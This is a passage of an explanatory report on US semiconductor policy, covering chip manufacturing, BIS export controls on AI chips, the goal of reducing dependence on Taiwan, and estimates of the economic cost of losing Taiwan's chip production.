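# US government goals in semiconductors: less reliance on Taiwan, a lasting technological lead, and denying advanced AI chips to China

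## How are advanced chips made, and how does the US government control them?

The US government tries to influence where companies make advanced computer chips, and who can buy them, through subsidies, tax credits, shareholdings in companies, tariffs and export rules. Its stated aims are to make the country less dependent on factories in Taiwan, keep American technology ahead, and keep the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) from China. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. An AI chip, or accelerator, does enormous numbers of multiplications at once, because most of the computation in training or running an AI model is multiplication.

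No country makes advanced chips alone. American companies design them, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them on Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. This division of labour explains why the US government worries about Taiwan and why it has power over what China can buy.

### From a design in California to a data centre

Nvidia's H200 AI chip is a typical example. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs and sells the chip but owns no chip factory. Its engineers write the circuit's logic as code. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the code into a layout of 80 billion transistors and checks it for faults before manufacturing begins. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, works the same way. Most EDA software comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned company that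 grew out of an American firm.

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry. Taiwan's foundries together have over 78% of the market, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. TSMC makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 30 centimetres across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects one layer of the pattern onto it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and lays down new material, then repeats the process for the next layer. Completing all the layers takes months. The H200's processor is very large for a single chip, about 814 square millimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer and every defect is expensive.

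Engineers call each generation of this manufacturing technology a process node and name it in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. The number once measured part of the transistor, but it no longer does. On a 3nm chip, the gates of neighbouring transistors are more than 40 nanometres apart. A smaller number still means that more transistors fit into the same area and that each one uses less electricity, which matters a great deal to a company running a hundred thousand chips. The most sought-after AI chips do not always use the newest node. For example, TSMC makes the H200 on a version of its 5nm generation.

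Lithography machines project the chip's pattern onto the wafer, and how fine a pattern they can print depends mainly on the wavelength of their light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and draws much finer lines in a single exposure, but it is very hard to produce. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors then guide the light to the wafer through a vacuum, because air and glass would absorb it. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines, though it builds their light source in San Diego.

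A foundry without EUV can still reach 7nm, and with effort go somewhat further, by exposing the same layer several times with the older light. This takes more steps and spoils more chips. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese foundries should in principle be unable to make chips at the 3nm and 2nm nodes without ASML's EUV machines.

A chip factory needs its other machines as much as its lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both Californian, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most of the equipment that deposits thin films of material and etches them away. Tokyo Electron also leads in the machines that apply the light-sensitive coating. KLA, also Californian, leads in inspection machines, which foundries use to find out why their chips are failing. TSMC buys from these four companies and from ASML, which makes lithography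 machines, and it could not run a leading-edge production line without the three American suppliers.

An AI processor needs memory that can keep up with it. To produce each word of an answer, the processor has to move a large part of the model's stored numbers from memory to its arithmetic units, which sit idle if the numbers arrive late. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is designed to reduce this delay. The manufacturer stacks eight or more memory chips, runs thousands of tiny vertical wires through the stack, and places it millimetres from the processor. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as its earlier H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and moves data about 40% faster. Nvidia sold the H200 as a new and better product, and these memory improvements do make it better for running large models.

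Only two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one US company, Micron, make HBM in quantity. Tung describes South Korea as dominant in this market. Although Micron is American, it has so far made its HBM mostly in Taiwan and Japan. Companies throughout the supply chain often have their headquarters and factories in different countries.

A step called advanced packaging connects the processor to its memory. Ordinary packaging fixes one chip to a small circuit board whose wires are too coarse for the traffic between an AI processor and its memory. In advanced packaging, the foundry sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on another slab of silicon, called an interposer, which has much finer wiring. TSMC also does most of this work for AI chips, chiefly in Taiwan. Packaging can also join several processors into one. Lithography machines cannot print a single piece of silicon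 much larger than the H200's, so Nvidia's next generation, the B200, consists of two large pieces that behave as one chip. This technique creates a problem for regulators because, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out, a company that cannot get the best chips may be able to group several older ones and recover part of the performance.

After the H200s are packaged and tested, contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount them in servers, typically eight to a machine. The servers go to a data centre, where cables connect thousands of chips into one system. Many users rent computing power over a network from the company that runs the data centre, which may be on another continent, rather than buying the chips.

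### How an export control works

Countries that control essential steps in this chain can deny others access to them. In a study from some years ago, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that export controls were possible because the United States and a few democratic allies were the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs. The claim about chips is now weaker, since China's Huawei has AI chips of its own, but the claim about inputs has held up better. In another paper, CSET described the United States as strong in research, equipment, design software and intellectual property, and weak in factories for leading-edge chips.

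Most export controls require the seller to apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and BIS can refuse. Suppose a dealer in Germany wants to sell a hundred H200 chips to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. The dealer needs a US licence even though the chips came from Taiwan and no American is party to the deal. The reasons involve most parts of the export control system.

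The H200 is on the Commerce Control List, which catalogues "dual-use" items. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2018) defines these as items that have civilian uses as well as military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and, in a separate paragraph, HBM. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain AI chips. Technical thresholds, described in a later section, determine which chips an entry covers. Most everyday chips fall outside these two entries.

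The same statute covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, such as from Germany to Japan, and "in-country transfers", where an item gets a new user or use without crossing a border. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export.

The United States has jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), US export regulations apply to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified technology or software. They also apply if the item comes from a plant, or from a "major component" of a plant, that is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. Every leading-edge foundry uses American tools, so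 practically every advanced chip in the world meets this part of the test. The other part concerns the item's destination or recipient, and BIS can define it narrowly or broadly. In 2020 BIS applied it to a single customer, Huawei. The Congressional Research Service recounts that any firm anywhere that used US technology to make chips for Huawei came under US controls. For AI chips, the destination now includes the whole world, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. A chip can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence. For example, an H200 bound for a Japanese car maker is subject to US rules but generally doesn't need one.

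The German dealer needs one because of the buyer's parent. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. China is among them, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong; the rules name Macau separately. The group follows the State Department's embargo list, so when State took Cambodia off that list in November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed D:5 to match. For AI chips, location is only half of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, restates the existing requirement: sellers need a licence for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. An office in Tokyo does not change that. (The rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order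 has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US regulations. The chips are the same ones.)

Whether the dealer gets a licence now depends on the licence review policy, the rule by which BIS judges applications of a given kind. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception. Under "case by case" review, officials weigh the facts without a presumption either way. Some rules have used a presumption of approval. One product can fall under two policies at once. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put H200s shipped from the United States to users in China under case-by-case review, if the seller meets a list of conditions, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The German dealer would therefore probably be refused, while an American exporter selling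 directly to Shanghai might be approved.

The choice of policy affects how many companies apply, because they seldom do so when they expect a refusal. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that the change of policy alone would add about a hundred applications a year.

BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whom the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them, often for goods that others in the same country could buy without one. Cadence, the design software company, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution on the list since 2015. The Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million.

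The list is weak because it restricts only the companies it names. Huawei, which is on the list, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. BIS did not add Honor to the list, and Honor resumed buying American technology. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension through January 10, 2027. For now, the list's restrictions generally don't apply to an unlisted subsidiary, but the headquarters test for AI chips still does if the parent is Chinese.

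### Who decides

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the president. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, governs exports of dual-use goods. After its predecessor lapsed in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

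Officials who want to stop a chip sale and those who want to allow it can both find support in the Act's statement of policy. It calls for controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. But officials may use controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and they must keep checking that the controls do not damage US technological leadership, which under the U.S. Code "requires that United States persons are competitive in global markets".

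The Commerce Department's BIS writes the regulations and issues the licences. The Act exempts these rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so a new rule can bind companies the day it is published. BIS chairs an interagency process, which includes Defense and State, to review individual licence applications (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear weapons expertise, also reviews them. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go from a committee of officials to one of assistant secretaries, then to the cabinet, and finally to the president.

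The White House can also step in much earlier, while a rule is being written. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the legal authority to make the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Treasury's usual role in export policy is to run financial sanctions.

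## What are the three goals, and who has stated them?

Officials have stated the three goals in many places since 2022, including speeches, trade announcements and the preambles to BIS rules. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) comes closest to stating all three together. In it, the administration promised to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States, win a race for "global dominance" in AI, and deny adversaries advanced computing power, but it set no figure or date for any of these.

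### Less reliance on Taiwan

In August 2022, President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. A month later, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the act's $52 billion was meant to restore American leadership in making chips and to reduce "our overreliance on foreign-produced chips".

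The Commerce Department, which hands out the money, set measurable targets for this. According to MNI's *Raimondo Unveils Long Term Goals for CHIPS and Science Act*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in February 2023 that by 2030 the country would have at least two new clusters of factories for leading-edge logic chips (which do calculations rather than store data) and several large plants for advanced packaging. A year later, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she said she expected the United States to make roughly 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero.

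The 20% was a forecast ("we anticipate"), not a commitment. The 2030 date still affected spending, as Raimondo said her department was turning down worthy projects that would open after 2030. She also wanted leading-edge memory production "at scale" and a reliable domestic supply of the older chips used in cars and medical devices, but she gave no percentage for either.

Raimondo said in her speech that the country could not "overly rely on one part of the world", without naming Taiwan. Her successor under President Trump, Howard Lutnick, was blunter, telling the broadcaster NewsNation in September 2025 that the United States had to make more chips because China might invade Taiwan. Nusca (2025), in *Why the U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside*, quotes the objective as "maybe 50% market share" of the chips "we need for American consumption". Asia Business Daily's *US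 Commerce Secretary Pressures Taiwan* dates the interview to September 28 and reports that Lutnick had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan and wanted to raise the US share of production to 40% by the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

Lutnick's 50% is a share of the chips Americans use, not of the larger number Taiwan makes. Taiwan rejected the demand within days. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that negotiators had not discussed it and that Taiwan would not agree to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025).

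Lutnick has since changed his measure. When the United States and Taiwan reached a trade deal in January 2026, he said the objective was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, as Kapoor reported in *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs* (2026). Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that this would not happen even under the deal, according to Focus Taiwan. In September 2026 Lutnick told CNBC that Taiwan "will bring 40% of their chip production to America". For their TaiwanPlus report *Lutnick*, Chen and Chi asked trade officials in Taipei whether they had agreed to that, and had received no answer when it aired.

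These percentages are hard to compare because each is a share of a different total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's foundries make 100 leading-edge wafers a month, 90 of them in Taiwan, and that American customers use 60. Raimondo's forecast would come true if American factories made 20. Lutnick's 50% of American consumption would require 30, and moving 40% of Taiwan's production would require 36. "American consumption" is also vague, because it may or may not include the chips inside imported phones and servers.

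A share of wafers is also a poor measure of the danger that officials cite as their reason. Wafers that a factory in Arizona sends to Taiwan for packaging count in full towards the 20%, but a blockade would still cut off the finished chips. Raimondo's earlier list, which included packaging plants, described independence better in that respect than the percentage that replaced it in most discussion.

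### A lasting lead

Sullivan's speech on September 16, 2022, also changed what the government meant by staying ahead. Until then, export policy had followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies. As American chips improved, the government could allow exports of older ones, so China's access improved too and the gap stayed about the same. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the times, and he wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as processors and memory.

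One reason he gave was that progress in computing drives military modernisation and discoveries in nearly every science, which in turn bring economic growth. The other was that China, which he did not name in this passage, was "determined to overtake" American leadership and would spend almost without limit to do it.

Officials can check whether the country is two generations ahead by comparing the best chips each side makes, but they have no way to show that they have met the new standard, a lead as large as possible. The new standard also gave them a reason to slow China down as well as to speed America up, since either would widen the gap. Three weeks after the speech, BIS issued its first rule restricting AI chips to China. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that to prevail in its technological rivalry with China, Washington "needs a clear definition of success".

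Trump's language is stronger. The White House plan opens with his statement that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The more important change is in what counts as a lead. Sullivan mainly meant the ability to make better chips, while the plan argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. The administration therefore wants to export the whole "stack", from chips to models and applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance. On this view, an Indian data centre adds to the American lead if it runs American models on Nvidia chips instead of Chinese models on Huawei chips. Market share abroad would be a natural measure of this lead, but the plan gives no target for that either.

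In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Janet Egan describes this as a marked break with Biden, who had relied heavily on restricting chip exports. Biden's last major rule, in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Egan's colleague Vivek Chilukuri warns that the new approach's talk of "dominance" will not reassure foreign governments, which already worry about depending on American cloud companies. He has a point, because an adoption goal needs willing customers in a way that a goal of making the best chip does not.

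### Keeping AI chips from China

In its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained at length why it wanted to deny China these chips. It said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It also said that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS was also concerned about intelligence gathering.

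The stated aim was to limit China's access to chips, and its progress in AI, "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". Taken literally, this doesn't cover harmless uses of AI, but BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications to sell the chips to China, so a company running a video app faced much the same obstacle as a missile laboratory. BIS justified these broad restrictions by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion. Under this policy, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, which makes it harder to tell what a product is for.

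The second Trump administration began with the same goal. In its July 2025 plan, the White House called "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced AI computing power a matter of national security and geostrategic competition. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review for those chips, but kept the presumption of denial for anything more powerful. The government would now consider allowing sales of the older chips in a class that the Biden administration had tried to deny China entirely, while still holding back the newest.

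The official reasons changed too. In the preamble to the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) referred to America's "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI, and did not repeat its account of jamming, nuclear design and surveillance. It attached conditions to the sales, partly so that China's computing capabilities would not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". One caps shipments of each product to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended this exception to the denial goal by appealing to the goal of staying ahead. In the press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), he said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

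This is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, since China may buy an older generation while Americans buy the current one. But the limit is a fixed level of performance, which moves only if BIS rewrites the rule. Kessler seems to expect this, since he said controls "should evolve with changes in technology." The January rule also fits poorly with the argument from military-civil fusion. In 2022 BIS warned that military uses were hard to detect. It still forbids them, but now relies on sellers' certifications and buyers' screening of their own customers to prevent them.

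The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised weapons again in its rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. It wrote that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and carry out cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation campaigns. Theft of algorithms and disinformation were not among the uses BIS described in 2022. BIS did not list surveillance of Chinese citizens, which had been prominent in 2022.

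In the November wording, BIS also shifted its target to capable general-purpose models, on the theory that they could serve any of the military purposes listed. It said it wanted to undermine the ability of companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, whatever a company meant to do with its model. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it did not think they posed the same threat.

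Throughout these changes, both administrations have kept the most powerful chips from China and applied their restrictions to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Morrison Foerster see a long-term trend towards wider controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The January 2026 rule is the clearest step towards narrower ones. Some less advanced AI chips can be sold to China, and members of Congress have adjusted their language accordingly. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, welcomed the November rule by saying that America's "most advanced" AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

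Whether the policy has succeeded therefore depends on which statement is used. Under the 2022 reasoning, it succeeds if China's armed forces and security services do not benefit from advanced chips, which outsiders can hardly observe. The January 2026 rule sets an easier test, under which China must stay behind the United States in computing power and not get the newest chips. The November rule adds that Chinese companies should not be able to train advanced models on large amounts of rented American computing power without a licence. China could buy many thousands of H200s without breaching the January standard, but those purchases would look like failure by the 2022 standard.

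### Jobs, revenue and bargaining power

Some of the other motives that critics and reporters often attribute to chip policy, such as creating jobs, are official goals. Raimondo promised "hundreds of thousands of good-paying jobs", and the 2025 plan lists high-paying jobs as a benefit of chip factories before it mentions technological leadership or secure supplies. The Commerce Department's *Fact Sheet* on the January 2026 deal with Taiwan also cites jobs alongside national security. Outsiders have to infer how much weight officials give to jobs when the goals conflict.

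It is less clear whether revenue is a goal. The January rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test H200s before they go to China, and BIS says the test is meant to verify what the chips can do. But TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), an article in a legal journal, says they would presumably then be subject to a 25% tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule. Neither the rule's preamble nor the press release mentions raising money, but Trump said in his December announcement on social media that 25% would go to the United States. He appears to have wanted the revenue, though we can only guess whether he would have blocked the sales without it.

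The evidence that Washington uses chip controls to bargain with Beijing is weaker. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The president's speculation about a member of his own cabinet is better evidence than a critic's suspicion, but it is not a statement of policy. The timing of the November rule can be read two ways. The administration released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. A government trying to avoid friction would probably have waited, but one that wanted something to trade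 might have released the rule then.

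## How dependent is the United States on Taiwan, and what would losing its chips cost?

US officials usually justify relying less on Taiwan by citing its share of chip production, but their figures vary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips. The most common figure is 90%. In 2023 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said that some 70% of the world's semiconductors came from the island. The figures vary partly because officials count different things, such as high-end chips or all semiconductors.

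### Taiwan's share of what?

The 90% figure comes from a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's lobby group. BCG and SIA (2021) broke down the world's installed chip-making capacity in 2019 by location and process node. Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for logic chips below 10nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. These chips made up only 2% of world capacity for chips of all kinds, and Taiwan's share of that wider total was about 20%. The 10nm cut-off also excluded the best American factories. Intel was then starting production at a node with about the same transistor density as TSMC's 7nm, but the study placed it in the next class down because Intel called it 10nm.

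More recent estimates are lower. Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the news company, puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic capacity at 62%, based on 2024 data. Much of the difference from the 92% reported for five years earlier probably comes from how each study defines "cutting-edge". The market research firm TrendForce, whose figures Tung reproduces, counts everything at 16nm and below, which includes more of Intel's factories. By that definition, Taiwan already had only 68% in 2021, and TrendForce expects about 56% in 2030, a decline of 12 percentage points in nine years.

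Bessent's 97% is therefore hard to defend. It is far above 62%, though Mickle writes in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a February 2026 New York Times investigation, that Bessent was "slightly overstating industry estimates". The figure would be closer to the truth if Bessent meant only the newest chips, since TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan.

Blinken's 70% is wrong as a share of all semiconductors, but it is close to Taiwan's share of foundry revenue. BIS estimated that Taiwanese companies had 65% of that revenue in 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC alone had 72.5%, and three smaller foundries brought Taiwan's total to 78%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Foundry revenue share is a poor measure of dependence on the island because it counts chips TSMC makes in Arizona, Japan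 and China as Taiwan's and leaves out chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. It also rises when TSMC raises its prices.

Published accounts tend to describe AI chips as "mostly" made in Taiwan rather than give a number. Mickle, for example, writes that TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips mostly there. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, celebrated the company's first US-made AI chip in Phoenix, but that chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In December 2025 all seven of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan. Other companies, including Intel, do some advanced packaging elsewhere, so Taiwan's share of the world total is below 100%. For Nvidia, though, packaging is probably a tighter constraint than manufacturing the processor.

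| What is counted | Taiwan's share | Year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry revenue, by company | about 78% | 2026 | TrendForce |
| Logic capacity below 10nm | 92% | 2019 | BCG and SIA |
| Cutting-edge logic capacity | 62% | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
| Capacity at 6nm and below, if companies build what they have announced | 61% | 2029 | Tung |
| Less advanced logic capacity | 31% | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
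| Outsourced packaging and testing revenue (all types), by company | 58% | 2022 | Tung |

Production of older chips is leaving Taiwan faster than production of advanced chips, but it is largely moving to China. In forecasts Tung cites, Taiwan's share of capacity at 28nm and older nodes falls from 53% in 2021 to 26% in 2030, while China's rises from 22% to 53%. American buyers of these chips would depend less on Taiwan but be no safer in a war between China and the United States.

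### Why other factories could not fill the gap

A chip's layout follows one foundry's rules for the width and spacing of its wires, so a company that loses its foundry can't send the same files to another. Its engineers have to redo the layout, check it again, order new masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and wait months for the first wafers. The customer then has to test the new chip in its own product. This step, called qualification, can take a car maker a year or more for a safety part. Most companies settle their designs one to three years ahead of production, so few have a second version ready. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), written during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, contrasts chips with oil, which countries can stockpile or replace much more easily.

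The other foundries would also need spare capacity, and in 2026 there is little. Customers had booked all of TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm production in the second quarter. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, expected advanced packaging and HBM to stay in short supply for a long time. If Taiwan makes 62% of cutting-edge logic chips and every factory elsewhere raised its output by a tenth, the extra chips would replace about one-sixteenth of what Taiwan makes.

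BCG and SIA estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. It would probably take more now, because TSMC has since added a great deal of capacity in Taiwan and each new generation of factory costs more than the last. But in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), BCG and SIA expected production to be more spread out by 2032, helped by subsidies in several countries.

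Stockpiled chips would delay some of the harm. A confidential industry study from 2022 found that many of the largest US technology companies had enough chips to keep operating for several months. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* (2023) proposed a 25% tax credit for companies that hold more than 45 days' supply, and suggested that the Defense Department buy key chips years in advance, in some cases for the whole life of a weapon. Stockpiling works best for chips that stay the same for a decade. AI processors go out of date sooner, and supply is so short that AI companies would rather use them than store them. If Taiwan stopped production, these companies could keep running the chips already in their data centres, but they could not expand or replace chips that wore out.

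### Power cuts, earthquakes, blockade and war

How long a disruption lasts matters as much as how many factories it stops. A power cut can ruin the wafers inside the machines, and engineers then have to restart and recalibrate the equipment. In December 2020 one Taiwanese memory factory lost power for an hour, which affected 10% of the world's supply of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. In September 1999 an earthquake cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, and closed it for six days. BCG and SIA report that memory prices tripled and that shares in IBM, Hewlett Packard, Intel and Xerox lost between 18% and 40% of their value within a month. They attribute both to the earthquake, but the share prices are weak evidence of its effect, since IBM and Xerox issued profit warnings that October for other reasons. In both cases production resumed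 before most customers ran out of chips, but a worse earthquake could do lasting damage to the factories.

A Chinese blockade could stop Taiwan's chip factories without damaging them. Taiwan could not ship finished chips, and the factories would eventually run short of chemicals and electricity, because the island imports nearly all its fuel. Production could resume if the blockade ended.

An invasion might rule that out. Bloomberg Economics points out that many military targets in Taiwan sit close to its industry, so even precise strikes might hit chip factories. Cyberattacks could cut off the factories' power and water, and engineers might not come to work. A war would also remove China's own chips from the world market. China has 32% of the capacity for older chips, about as much as Taiwan.

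### What would it cost?

The chip industry commissioned its own estimate after a disagreement with the White House. In the autumn of 2021, officials called chip executives to a classified briefing on Taiwan. The executives doubted that China would move against the island, because doing so would badly damage its own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, national security adviser Jake Sullivan told them that autocrats might accept such losses and encouraged them to study the risk. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) then hired the consulting firm McKinsey to estimate what would happen if companies could not get chips from Taiwan.

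McKinsey's report remained confidential until Mickle described it in February 2026. McKinsey predicted that US economic output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, about twice the drop in the 2008 recession, and that China's would fall by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. Mickle doesn't explain how McKinsey calculated these figures or what period they cover, so readers can't check them. There is also reason for some caution because the SIA was lobbying for chip subsidies in 2022 and the officials who encouraged the study wanted those subsidies too, although a confidential report would do little to persuade the public.

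Other estimates of the cost of losing the chips alone are much smaller. The 2021 study estimated that if Taiwan's foundries stopped completely for a year, they would lose $42 billion in revenue. The companies that build their chips into phones, computers and cars would lose $490 billion, because a product usually can't ship with one chip missing. These figures count lost sales rather than lost economic output, and they leave out the effects on everyone else. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2023 that a halt at TSMC would cost the world between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year for the first few years, which she called a "general estimate". The losses McKinsey estimated for the United States and China add up to $5.3 trillion, more than five times her upper figure for the whole world.

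Bloomberg Economics has published its method, so its estimate is easier to examine. Bloomberg starts with the fall in chip supply and assumes that industries that use chips cut production in proportion, so a car maker that gets 30% fewer chips makes 30% fewer cars. It then uses international trade data to trace the effect on other industries, such as steel makers that lose orders from car makers. Finally, it adds the effects of lost trade and falling financial markets. It makes quite different assumptions for a blockade and for a war between the United States and China.

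| Assumption | Blockade | War |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of phones and other advanced electronics | down 60% | down 75% outside China |
| Output of cars, home electronics and other products with older chips | down 30% | down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | none |
| Tariffs between US allies and China | 25% | 50% |
| Disruption of shipping at other Asian ports | no | yes |

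In the war scenario, world output falls by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, in the first year. The United States loses 6.6% and China 11%. South Korea, which is close to the fighting and makes a lot of electronics, loses 23%. Bloomberg forecasts that a blockade would cut world output by 5%, which Chatham House compares to the 2008–09 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Much of the estimated 9.6% loss from a war has little to do with Taiwan's chips. The industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of world output. If all of them lost three-quarters of their production, the direct loss would be about 4%. The rest must come from damage to other industries, the end of trade between the two largest economies, blocked shipping and falling markets. More chip factories in Arizona would reduce the damage from missing chips, but they would not reopen sea lanes or restore trade with China. The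 blockade estimate is therefore more useful for judging the benefits of moving production, although it also includes tariffs and a fall in markets.

The results also depend heavily on how easily industries can work around missing chips. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a war would rise from 9.6% of world output to more than 15%. McKinsey may have assumed something closer to this, which would help to explain why its US loss from missing chips alone is larger than Bloomberg's US loss from a war. Estimates for China also vary. In January 2024 Bloomberg expected a war to cost China 16.7% of its output, compared with 11% in the 2026 version, while its figure for the United States hardly changed. The 2026 version assumes that China would stop exporting chips and keep them for its own factories, which reduces its loss. Both versions,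 like McKinsey's study, show China losing more than the United States, which matters to the argument over whether chips protect Taiwan from attack.

Bloomberg's trade data are from 2022, before most of the spending on AI data centres, so its model may understate what the United States would lose now. Bloomberg Economics says a crash in AI shares could also make the loss larger than the model predicts. The model leaves out any Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets. It also assumes a relatively mild war, in which the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. The estimate covers only the first year, but if the fighting destroyed TSMC's factories, the losses would continue until new ones were built.

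## How do subsidies, tax credits and government shareholdings bring chip factories to the United States?

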